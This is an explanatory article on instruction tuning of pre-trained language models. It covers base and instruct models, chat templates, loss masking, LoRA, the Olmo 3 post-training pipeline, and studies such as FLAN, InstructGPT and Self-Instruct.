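# Instruction tuning of pre-trained language models and its effect on their behaviour

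## What a base model does and what instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict text, using trillions of words from the web, books and code. They then train it further on a far smaller collection of requests, each paired with a good response. After this second step, the model answers what a user types instead of continuing the text. The method took its present form in 2021 and is now standard practice. Researchers still disagree about how much it teaches a model and how much it only brings out abilities from the earlier training.

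### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and divides the rest among other words. Common English words are usually one token each, while a 12-word German title in the same book breaks into 27 tokens.

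To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens that follow it, the probability of a whole continuation y is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A continuation is likely when each of its tokens is likely given everything before it. The formula has no term for questions, answers or users.

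The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, and people often call all of them weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. Pre-training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program works through a very large body of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody needs to label the data, because the text already contains the right answer at every position. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training that models are usually trained on 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and that laboratories collect and filter 10 to 20 times as many to get them.

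A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained. To predict text well, a model must learn a lot besides grammar. For example, it needs some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is" and a fact about Virginia Woolf to complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*.

### One question, two continuations

Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?", while an instruct model answers that it is Paris. This example comes from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book. Ivison's 2026 lecture, *Language Model Post-Training*, gives a similar example in which "What is 2+2?" is followed by "Also, can you solve (2+2+1+1)÷12?" Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, reprint two failures from OpenAI's early work with its GPT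 models. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." A request to translate "The small dog" into French produced an English sentence about the dog crossing the road.

A base model may follow the question about France with either another question or an answer, because both patterns occur in its training text. Quizzes and worksheets follow one question with another, while lists of frequently asked questions follow each question with its answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of questions like this one appear in quizzes and 40% in question-and-answer pages. A base model that has learned these proportions perfectly will produce another question about 60% of the time, even if its weights encode the answer, because pre-training rewards only matching the text.

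Lambert's lecture compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same Llama model, names Bush in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models contain the fact, but they respond to the prompt differently. Tülu 3 405B had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning, however, so its tidier reply cannot be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

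Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on how researchers test reasoning, that it is unsound to treat a base model's answers as a sign of its abilities. A base model produces likely text, and likely text includes wrong answers. Textbooks print mistaken solutions on purpose and then explain the mistake, so a base model given a multiple-choice question might reasonably choose the wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. They found such passages in one open pre-training corpus, including a "common mistake in applying the demand and supply framework". Better data would not remove the problem, since good textbooks contain these passages. The argument is persuasive about failures, because a wrong answer from a base model may reflect the kind of document that the prompt resembled. The model may still have the ability in question, and a better prompt often shows that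 it does.

The simplest improvement is to make the prompt look like a document in which answers follow questions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", after which "Charles" and then "Darwin" become the probable tokens. Adding in-context examples helps further. A user who wants the capital of France can first write question-and-answer pairs giving Madrid as the capital of Spain and Warsaw as the capital of Poland, then end with the question about France. "Paris" is now the most likely continuation, though the model's weights have not changed. However, the user must write the examples, they take up space in every prompt, and the model tends to add a new question after "Paris" because that also continues the pattern. Even so, this was a common way to get one model to do many tasks around the release of GPT-3 in 2020.

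### Training on instructions and responses

Instruction tuning removes the need for such arrangements by changing the weights. It uses instruction-response pairs. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, writes each pair as (x, y), where x is a request in ordinary language and y is the response the model should learn to give. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on such responses by raising the probability of each of their tokens, much as pre-training does. It is called supervised because someone has chosen each response as a good one. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs that cover many kinds of request, and it aims to make the model follow instructions in general, including ones unlike any in the data. An instruct model is a released model that has had this training, often followed by further stages.

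Developers put each pair into a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's text ends and the model's begins. Chan and colleagues consider the template important to the change in behaviour. The markers should not occur in the pre-training text, and in the tuning data a successful response always follows the marker that introduces the model's turn. The model still predicts the next token, but after that marker a plausible continuation is an answer rather than the list of further quiz questions.

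Instruction tuning uses much less data than pre-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), a study of how models come to describe themselves, gives the example of about 0.6 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after 4 trillion tokens of pre-training, or roughly one SFT token for every 6,700 pre-training tokens.

Several other techniques also adapt a pre-trained model, and the names overlap in everyday use.

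| Technique | What it uses | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text placed before or around the request; the weights stay fixed | Getting a particular output now |
| Continued pre-training | More ordinary documents, typically from one field | Adapting to the field's language and facts |
| Single-task fine-tuning | Labelled examples of one task | Doing that task well |
| Instruction tuning | Instruction-response pairs for many tasks | Following instructions, familiar or new |
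| Preference training | Judgements of which response is better | Making responses more helpful, honest or safe |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for responses that the model itself produces | Raising the score |

Single-task fine-tuning is the method most similar to instruction tuning. A team that wants to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable can train a model on labelled reviews, sometimes by adding a small classifying component to the network. The resulting model sorts reviews and may do little else. The same reviews can also become one task among hundreds in an instruction-tuning set, once someone has wrapped each in a request such as "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?" SFT names the training procedure, so the term can apply to either case, although many writers use it as a synonym for instruction tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to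 them to reduce the resources that training needs, and it works with most of the kinds of data in the table.

Preference data is easier for people to supply, since they can judge a response without being able to write it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair of replies to a question about garlic and colds. According to the chosen reply, garlic may help but "may make you stink"; according to the rejected one, it may be among the best natural antibiotics. Training then raises the probability of replies like the chosen one relative to those like the rejected one, whereas SFT alone uses only the good example.

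In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each response receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a second network that has learned to predict human preferences. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is both preference training and reinforcement learning. The score can also come from checking whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning are collectively called "post-training".

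### From multi-task fine-tuning to today's recipes

Instruction tuning grew out of multi-task fine-tuning, which trains one model on many language tasks at once. In 2019, Google's T5 made this easier by treating every task as text in and text out. FLAN and T0 followed in 2021, with tasks phrased as instructions. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, InstructGPT in January 2022 and ChatGPT that November, according to the timeline in Schmidt's *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning* (2023). Several open replications followed in 2023, including OpenAssistant, Tülu and Alpaca, which was trained on a stronger model's answers (RLHF Book, *Lecture 2*).

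InstructGPT was trained in three steps: SFT, the training of a model to score responses, and reinforcement learning against that score. Later recipes added stages and much more data. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts instruction tuning at about 10,000 examples in the InstructGPT period and about a million in Tülu 3, from late 2024. Tülu 3 then added about a million preference pairs and a short run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 made reinforcement learning the main part of training. An earlier experimental version, R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with no SFT, so the instruction-tuning stage is not strictly necessary. R1 itself used SFT at two points. In 2026 several developers, beginning with Xiaomi and its MiMo-V2-Flash, adopted a different sequence. They start with a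 general round of SFT, then train separate copies of the model to specialise in different fields, and finally train one model to learn from all the specialists.

SFT is now a modest part of post-training. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. Differences between a current assistant and its base model therefore reflect much more than instruction tuning.

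### Instruction data inside pre-training

Base models have also become a less clean point of comparison, because many developers now insert a stage called midtraining between pre-training and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) describes it as a phase that mixes general text with more specialised material, often including data in instruction format. Unlike continued pre-training, it keeps some of the general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) adds that the objective is still next-token prediction. Because midtraining comes before post-training, developers commonly release the resulting model as a base model.

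The Allen Institute for AI's fully open models show how much instruction data can go into a base model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the midtraining pool for OLMo 2 held 17 billion tokens of FLAN instruction data. For its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, including 5 billion from FLAN and 1.1 billion from the instruction-tuning set for Tülu 3. Together, these 6.1 billion tokens are about ten times the 0.6 billion in Šekrst's example of an entire SFT stage, and all of them are used to train Olmo 3 Base. The mix also has several billion tokens of worked reasoning, much of it generated by other models. Recent coding models go further. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports midtraining stages of hundreds of billions of tokens, with a large share of data on multi-step software tasks.

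Some instruction-like text enters pre-training data unintentionally. Šekrst notes that the pre-training corpus of OLMo 2 contains transcripts of conversations with AI assistants, whereas the Pile corpus dates from before such transcripts were common.

It is harder to say how much difference this makes. Liu and colleagues mixed FLAN data, at 5% of the total, into the later training of small models (up to a billion parameters), then fine-tuned them on LIMA, a small set of general instruction-response pairs. For the largest model, adding the FLAN data changed the error in predicting held-out LIMA text by no more than a thousandth. But they measured the models after fine-tuning, when any advantage from the FLAN data may have disappeared, and did not test whether the models had begun to answer questions before fine-tuning. Lambert remarks that midtraining and better data mixtures are making base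 models more flexible.

The choice of base model therefore matters when measuring the effect of instruction tuning. If the base model has already trained on billions of tokens of instructions, the comparison will understate what such data can do. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) chose OpenAI's older davinci-002 as its main base model for a related reason: newer ones such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the outputs of other language models.

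## How the training step works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and responses, such as the question "What is the capital of France?" and the response "Paris." Each training step converts the pairs into sequences of tokens, calculates the probability the model assigns to each response, and adjusts the weights to increase it. A training run repeats this step thousands of times, each time with a different batch of pairs.

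### From a pair to a row of tokens

A program first places the pair in the chat template. In the template for Llama 3.1, every message begins with a header, which consists of the role name ("user" or "assistant") between an opening and a closing special token. The text of the message and an end-of-turn token follow the header. The example about France becomes a user header, the question, an end-of-turn token, an assistant header, "Paris." and a second end-of-turn token. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced the first Tülu models, used a simpler layout with a single marker in front of each message.

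The tokeniser then converts the row into numbers, with a separate number for each special token. A well-built chat program never produces these special numbers from user input, so a user can't forge the start of the model's turn by typing the marker.

The program that runs the model stops generating text when the model produces the end-of-turn token. Without this token, the text would continue up to a length limit. Every response in the training data ends with it, so the model learns to predict it once an answer is complete. This is why an instruct model can name the president and stop, whereas a base model goes on to other politicians. When someone uses the finished model, the program builds the same layout up to the assistant header, and the model continues from there.

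Templates have become more elaborate as models have learned to use software tools. In *Olmo 3*, a system message at the start describes the tools, special tokens surround each tool call, and the results appear under a separate "environment" role. For the Instruct model, special tokens worked better in preliminary experiments than the same tags written as ordinary text.

### Computing the loss

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the response. If x is everything up to the end of the assistant header and y₁ to yₙ are the response tokens, the usual loss is:

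L = −(1/n) × [ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero for a probability of 1 and increasingly negative as the probability approaches zero, so the minus sign makes the loss a positive number that grows as predictions get worse. The terms in brackets add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole response, so reducing the loss makes that response more likely.

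Suppose that the response has three tokens, "Paris", the full stop and the end-of-turn token, and that the model gives them these invented probabilities:

| Response token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Full stop | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| End of turn | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The negative logarithms of the three probabilities add up to 1.31, and dividing by three gives a loss of about 0.44. The end-of-turn token contributes most because the model gives it the lowest probability. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. It can therefore compute all three probabilities in one pass, without generating anything.

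The sum excludes the tokens of the question and the headers. In practice, the training program does this by loss masking: it computes a prediction at every position, then multiplies each term by 1 if the token belongs to a response and by 0 if it does not. In a conversation with several turns, the sum includes every assistant message but no user messages. The masked tokens still affect training. The prediction of "Paris" depends on the question, so the update also changes how the network processes questions.

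Training programs differ in how they combine the loss terms from several examples. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) averaged the loss over the response tokens in each group of two sequences, whereas the Allen Institute for AI's own run for OLMo 2 1B summed it. If one group contains 10 response tokens and another 1,000, averaging gives each token in the first group 100 times the weight of a token in the second, while summing gives them equal weight.

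### Updating the weights

The training program next calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It works backwards through the network from the loss. At the output, the size of the gradient for a correct token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. In the example, that difference is 0.4 for "Paris", 0.1 for the full stop and 0.5 for the end-of-turn token. The update therefore depends mostly on the tokens that the model predicted poorly.

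In its simplest form, the update is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Most training programs use a refinement called Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of its earlier gradients. They also combine many examples before each update, so that no single example changes the weights too much. In Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter models, each SFT update used about a million tokens. To avoid wasting space, the program packs several short conversations into one sequence of up to 32,768 tokens.

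The training step is much like the one in pre-training, except for the mask and the settings. For example, the learning rate for Olmo 3 7B Instruct was 0.00008 during SFT, about a quarter of the peak rate in pre-training.

### Should the instruction count too?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two common reasons for masking the instruction. The model's job is to write responses, so learning to predict users' questions wastes part of the training signal, and it may lead the model to memorise the prompts. But a model might also learn something useful by predicting instructions. OpenAI's fine-tuning service once offered a compromise. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024), it gave prompt tokens a weight of 0.01 by default, against 1 for response tokens, and its documentation suggested that this could stabilise training when responses were short.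 OpenAI removed the option in January 2024.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested the effect of counting instructions in full when computing the loss. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven data sets, either with the loss on responses only or with the loss on both instructions and responses, excluding the template's own tokens. Including the instructions raised the average score on 18 language tasks for all seven data sets. It also usually improved results on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model rates the tested model's reply above one from an older OpenAI model.

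The benefit was largest when the data had long instructions and short responses, and when there were few examples. In the first case, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% on a set selected for its usefulness on multiple-choice questions. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of the number of examples by drawing samples of different sizes from the Tülu 2 data while keeping instructions about ten times as long as responses.

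Their explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns the particular responses in its training data too closely. A short response provides few tokens to learn from, so a model can soon memorise it. Training the model to predict the instruction as well gives it something else to fit. In support of this, models trained on both the instruction and the response had a higher loss on their training data but a lower loss on new instruction data, and their outputs resembled the training examples less.

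The win rate more than doubled in the best cases, but from a very low level. On the 1,030 examples of LIMA, it did not rise (33.1% against 32.9%). The untuned base model averaged 49.3 on the 18 language tasks, higher than any of the response-only models. Most of the improvement on those tasks came from losing less of what the base model could already do. Shi and colleagues do not propose replacing the standard method.

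Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They gave the prompt and the response separate weights between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.2, and trained five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three data sets. They tried 35 usable combinations of weights for each of the 15 pairings of model and data set, training 525 models in total. The standard weights, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, never had the best average score. Full weight on both, the method of Shi and colleagues, scored best in one pairing. The best combination for each pairing beat the standard one by 6.55% on average.

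That average overstates the gain a developer could expect. It compares the best of 35 results with one fixed result, and the same tests are used to choose the best and to measure its advantage. If all 35 combinations were equally good and differed only by chance, there would still be about a 65% chance that the standard one came first in none of the 15 settings. The gain was below 5% in nine settings. It was above 10% in the other six, which is harder to attribute to chance, but each combination had only one training run, so one unlucky baseline run could produce a large difference.

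The two studies' findings also conflict on which data benefit. Shi and colleagues found the largest gains where instructions were long compared with responses, while Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight tended to be higher where responses were long compared with prompts. The second pattern rests on only three data sets, so it is weak evidence against the first. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that response-only training lowered the probability the model assigned to prompts. They suggest that this might harm its understanding of instructions, but did not test this directly.

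A smaller experiment had results consistent with those of Shi and colleagues. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic examples and scored 39.4 with the prompt included in the loss and 38.7 with it masked. Without English and French, the scores were 31.8 and 29.7. Including the prompt in the loss seems worth trying when there are few examples or the answers are very short. For large sets with full-length responses, there is little reason to expect much benefit, and masking remains the usual choice.

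### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory because the program must store each weight along with its gradient and Adam's running averages, often at higher precision. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the number of weights in training. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

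W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank, r, sets how thin the matrices A and B are, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and r is 8. A reduces a list of 4,096 numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096 to produce a correction to the output of W. A and B contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for this matrix. Full fine-tuning would train all 16.8 million numbers in W, which is 256 times as many.

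At the start of training, A is random and B contains only zeros, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly like the original. After training, a developer can add the product to W permanently or keep A and B as a separate file, called an adapter. One server can hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters for different users. LoRA mainly reduces memory use and communication between chips. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out that, contrary to popular belief, LoRA adds some arithmetic to each training step.

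The method rests on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only a simple, low-rank change to each matrix. Full fine-tuning makes higher-rank changes. Biderman and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), found that capturing 90% of the variation in its updates takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. A low-rank change could still work equally well, since different weights can produce much the same behaviour, so it is more useful to compare the resulting models than their weight updates.

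In an early comparison on Llama 2 7B, Biderman and colleagues found that adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both continued pre-training and instruction tuning. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning.

To examine which conditions matter, Thinking Machines later trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on the Tülu 3 instruction data and on a set of worked reasoning. They tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at nearly the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, which happened later at higher ranks. Thinking Machines interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity.

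Three other details affected the result:

- **Which matrices LoRA changes.** Many earlier users applied it only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Thinking Machines did better with the other main type, the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. This was true even when both adapters had about 0.25 billion parameters.
- **The learning rate.** The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both will be unfair to one of them.
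- **The batch size.** In some settings, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning when each update combined many examples, and a higher rank did not help.

In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the training supplies. Their mathematics experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit (right or wrong), the run supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. An SFT example can supply information at every token, so SFT uses up an adapter's capacity much faster.

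A larger comparison suggests that LoRA comes very close to full fine-tuning but does not equal it. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two methods in 72 cases, using the same model, data and batch size for both. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss on held-out data every time. LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training between 3% and 13% of the parameters. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times that for full fine-tuning, so the tenfold rule is only approximate.

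For most instruction tuning, then, a developer whose hardware has limited memory loses little by using LoRA, as long as the rank is high enough, all layers are included and the learning rate is chosen for LoRA. However, both of these newer studies judged SFT mainly by loss, and two models with the same loss can still behave differently, for instance in how much they forget.

### A complete pipeline: Olmo 3

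Few developers publish the data and settings for every stage of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025. There are two main lines. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The Instruct model does not start its training from the base model. It starts from the SFT version of Think, so the 7B model goes through four stages:

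| Stage | Data | Length of training | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning | 2.27 million examples (45.4 billion tokens) | 2 passes | 0.00005 |
| SFT on direct answers | 2.15 million examples (3.4 billion tokens) | 2 passes | 0.00008 |
| Preference training | 260,000 pairs of responses | 1 pass | 0.000001 |
| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 prompts | 450 steps | 0.000001 |

In a test on an intermediate 7B model, the extra reasoning stage raised the average score after SFT from 44.5 to 47.8, and the model still gave short answers without the reasoning format.

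The preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which measures changes in the probability of each response against a frozen copy of the model from before the stage. In many of the pairs of responses, a large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. In the last stage, the model writes eight responses to each prompt. A program checks the answers to mathematics, coding and precise instructions, and a judge model scores general chat. A response counts as good if it scores above the average for its group.

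The scores of Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each stage show how the work divides:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| HumanEvalPlus (coding) | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
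| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged quality of replies) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

By the end of SFT, the model follows instructions nearly as well as it ever will, and its safety score is as high as after the later stages. DPO then doubles the judged quality of its replies, and most of its ability on hard mathematics also develops in the stages after SFT. Factual recall, however, ends lower than it was after SFT, by far more than the usual variation between runs of the same test.

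The table has no column for the base model because the institute tested it differently, with examples in the prompt. The 7B base model scored 66.9 on MMLU with five examples. After SFT, the instruct model scored almost the same, 67.1, with no examples, but the difference in method prevents an exact comparison.

SFT can teach a model to solve hard problems, but how much it contributes depends heavily on the responses in its training data. Olmo 3 7B Think scored 57.6 on AIME 2025 after SFT alone, compared with 7.2 for Instruct at the same point, and the two later stages raised Think's score only to 64.6. Think's training examples contained long worked solutions, and it could write out similar reasoning during the test.

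The Think model's performance fell, however, when the institute continued SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B. The same kind of text was still useful in DPO as the preferred response in a pair. After another 21 days of reinforcement learning, the 32B Think model's score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The institute released this version in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1.

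Choosing the published settings still took a good deal of trial and error. For the 32B Think model, the team tried four learning rates for SFT, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, and merged the weights of two of the resulting models. They chose between candidates partly by benchmark scores and partly by a "vibe test", in which they asked the models questions and read the replies. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reused the SFT recipe with the same data, number of passes and learning rate, but started directly from the 7B base model.

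More recent open pipelines can be less linear. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model from the Marin project. Its released version descends from a network of 14 post-trained models, linked by SFT, reinforcement learning, a form of preference training and weight merging. Most of these models got worse on at least some tests even as the overall result improved.

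## Instruction data and learning to follow new instructions

No training set can include every request that users will make. Instruction tuning is useful because training on some instructions also improves a model's responses to others. Researchers test this by withholding certain tasks from training and measuring how well the model does them. The results depend heavily on the training data, which may come from older research data sets, paid writers or language models.

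### Withholding a whole type of task

In the best-known early test, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*) collected 62 public data sets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each data set, they wrote ten templates that turn its examples into requests, such as a question about whether a reviewer liked a film. Up to three of these templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a review. They trained a base model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and called the result FLAN. This training used about 250 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the number used in pre-training.

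If a model trains on one translation data set and then does well on another, this is weak evidence that it can follow new instructions. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted the data sets into 12 clusters by type of task and withheld whole clusters from training. To test a model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they removed every inference data set from training, along with the paraphrasing data sets, because the two tasks are similar. They did a separate training run for each withheld cluster. The test prompts contained an instruction but no worked examples.

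FLAN scored higher than the untuned model on most data sets, with clear gains in inference, question answering and translation. With its best template, it also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets when neither model had examples in its prompt. It beat GPT-3 on 10 data sets even when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The gains mostly disappeared on tasks that already look like ordinary text prediction, such as choosing how a paragraph ends, because a base model already continues text and an instruction to do so adds little. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks.

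Wei and colleagues increased the number of task clusters in the training data from one to seven, adding one at a time. The average score on the withheld tasks rose at nearly every step and had not levelled off at seven. They also trained versions without instructions, using either bare inputs and outputs or inputs preceded only by the data set's name. Both versions did much worse on new tasks. To do well on new tasks, the model therefore had to learn how the wording of a request relates to the task, as well as practise on many tasks.

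The effect of instruction tuning also depended on model size. Of five models with between 422 million and 137 billion parameters, the two largest improved on withheld tasks, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

Later results do not support a general size limit of this kind. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) compared T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that an open research collaboration trained in a similar way, with an untuned T5 model of the same size. On tasks new to both models, T0 scored 33.1 and T5 scored 25.7. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, a test of how well models follow precise instructions, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). Pre-training,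 instruction data and the later training stages had all changed by then, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

### Real requests and the InstructGPT comparison

FLAN's test tasks came from research and mostly had short answers that a program could score. By contrast, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that about 57% of requests from OpenAI's customers were for writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification and question answering.

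To build InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses to roughly 13,000 prompts for the SFT stage and later ranked model outputs for RLHF. The contractors also wrote most of the SFT prompts, and the rest came from customers.

In the most famous result, contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. However, the smaller model had gone through RLHF as well as SFT, so this result does not measure the effect of instruction tuning alone.

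The comparisons among models with 175 billion parameters are more informative:

| First model | Second model | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) | GPT-3 | 85% |
| InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) | GPT-3 with in-context examples | 71% |
| InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) | SFT only | 73% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | SFT only | 30% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | SFT only | 27% |

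Ouyang and colleagues rank plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with in-context examples, the SFT model and, highest, the RLHF model, InstructGPT. SFT therefore accounts for part of the improvement, and RLHF adds a good deal more. InstructGPT beat the SFT model about as often as it beat GPT-3 with in-context examples, which suggests that SFT had only a modest advantage over a well-chosen prompt.

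The last two rows compare sources of data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a million FLAN examples and, separately, on about a million T0 examples. Contractors usually preferred the model trained on 13,000 human demonstrations. However, those demonstrations had an advantage because a minority of their prompts came from the same service as the test prompts, and contractors based some of the others on uses that customers had described when applying for access. The contractors who judged the outputs also came from the team that had written the demonstration responses. OpenAI partly addressed this by testing on prompts from customers absent from the training data, and by checking that newly hired contractors had similar preferences. The result suggests that training on requests like those users make helps, but it does not show that human writing is better than templates for every purpose.

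Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the data. Its loss on held-out examples was lowest after the first pass, but human ratings kept improving with more training. Held-out loss can therefore be a poor guide to how people will rate a model's responses.

### Templates, writers and Self-Instruct

Turning existing data sets into instructions with templates takes little work because the answers already exist. Super-NaturalInstructions, a 2022 collection, pairs many language tasks with written definitions, and its test portion has 119 tasks with 100 examples each. Wang and colleagues note that reducing the number of examples per training task did not hurt performance on new tasks, so it is better to add tasks than to add examples of each. However, the range of requests that templates produce cannot go far beyond the research data sets they are built on.

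People can write more varied requests, but this is slow and expensive. Dolly, an open dataset written by people, has 15,011 instruction-response pairs. Writers also tend to think of familiar tasks.

Self-Instruct, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, reduces the human work to a short list of starting tasks. A base model then writes its own training data:

1. **Start a pool.** The researchers and their colleagues wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
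2. **Generate instructions.** A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and puts them in a prompt. The model continues the list with new ones.
3. **Identify classification tasks.** A second prompt, with 31 examples, gets the model to label each new task according to whether it has a small fixed set of answers.
4. **Generate examples.** For most tasks, the model writes an input and then an output. For classification tasks it writes the possible answers first and then an input to match each one. Otherwise it tends to produce inputs with the same answer, such as only grammatical sentences for a task about detecting errors.
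5. **Filter.** A new instruction joins the pool only if its similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. The program also removes duplicates, inputs with conflicting outputs, and instructions that mention images or graphs.
6. **Repeat** from the second step until the pool is large enough, then train the model on the result.

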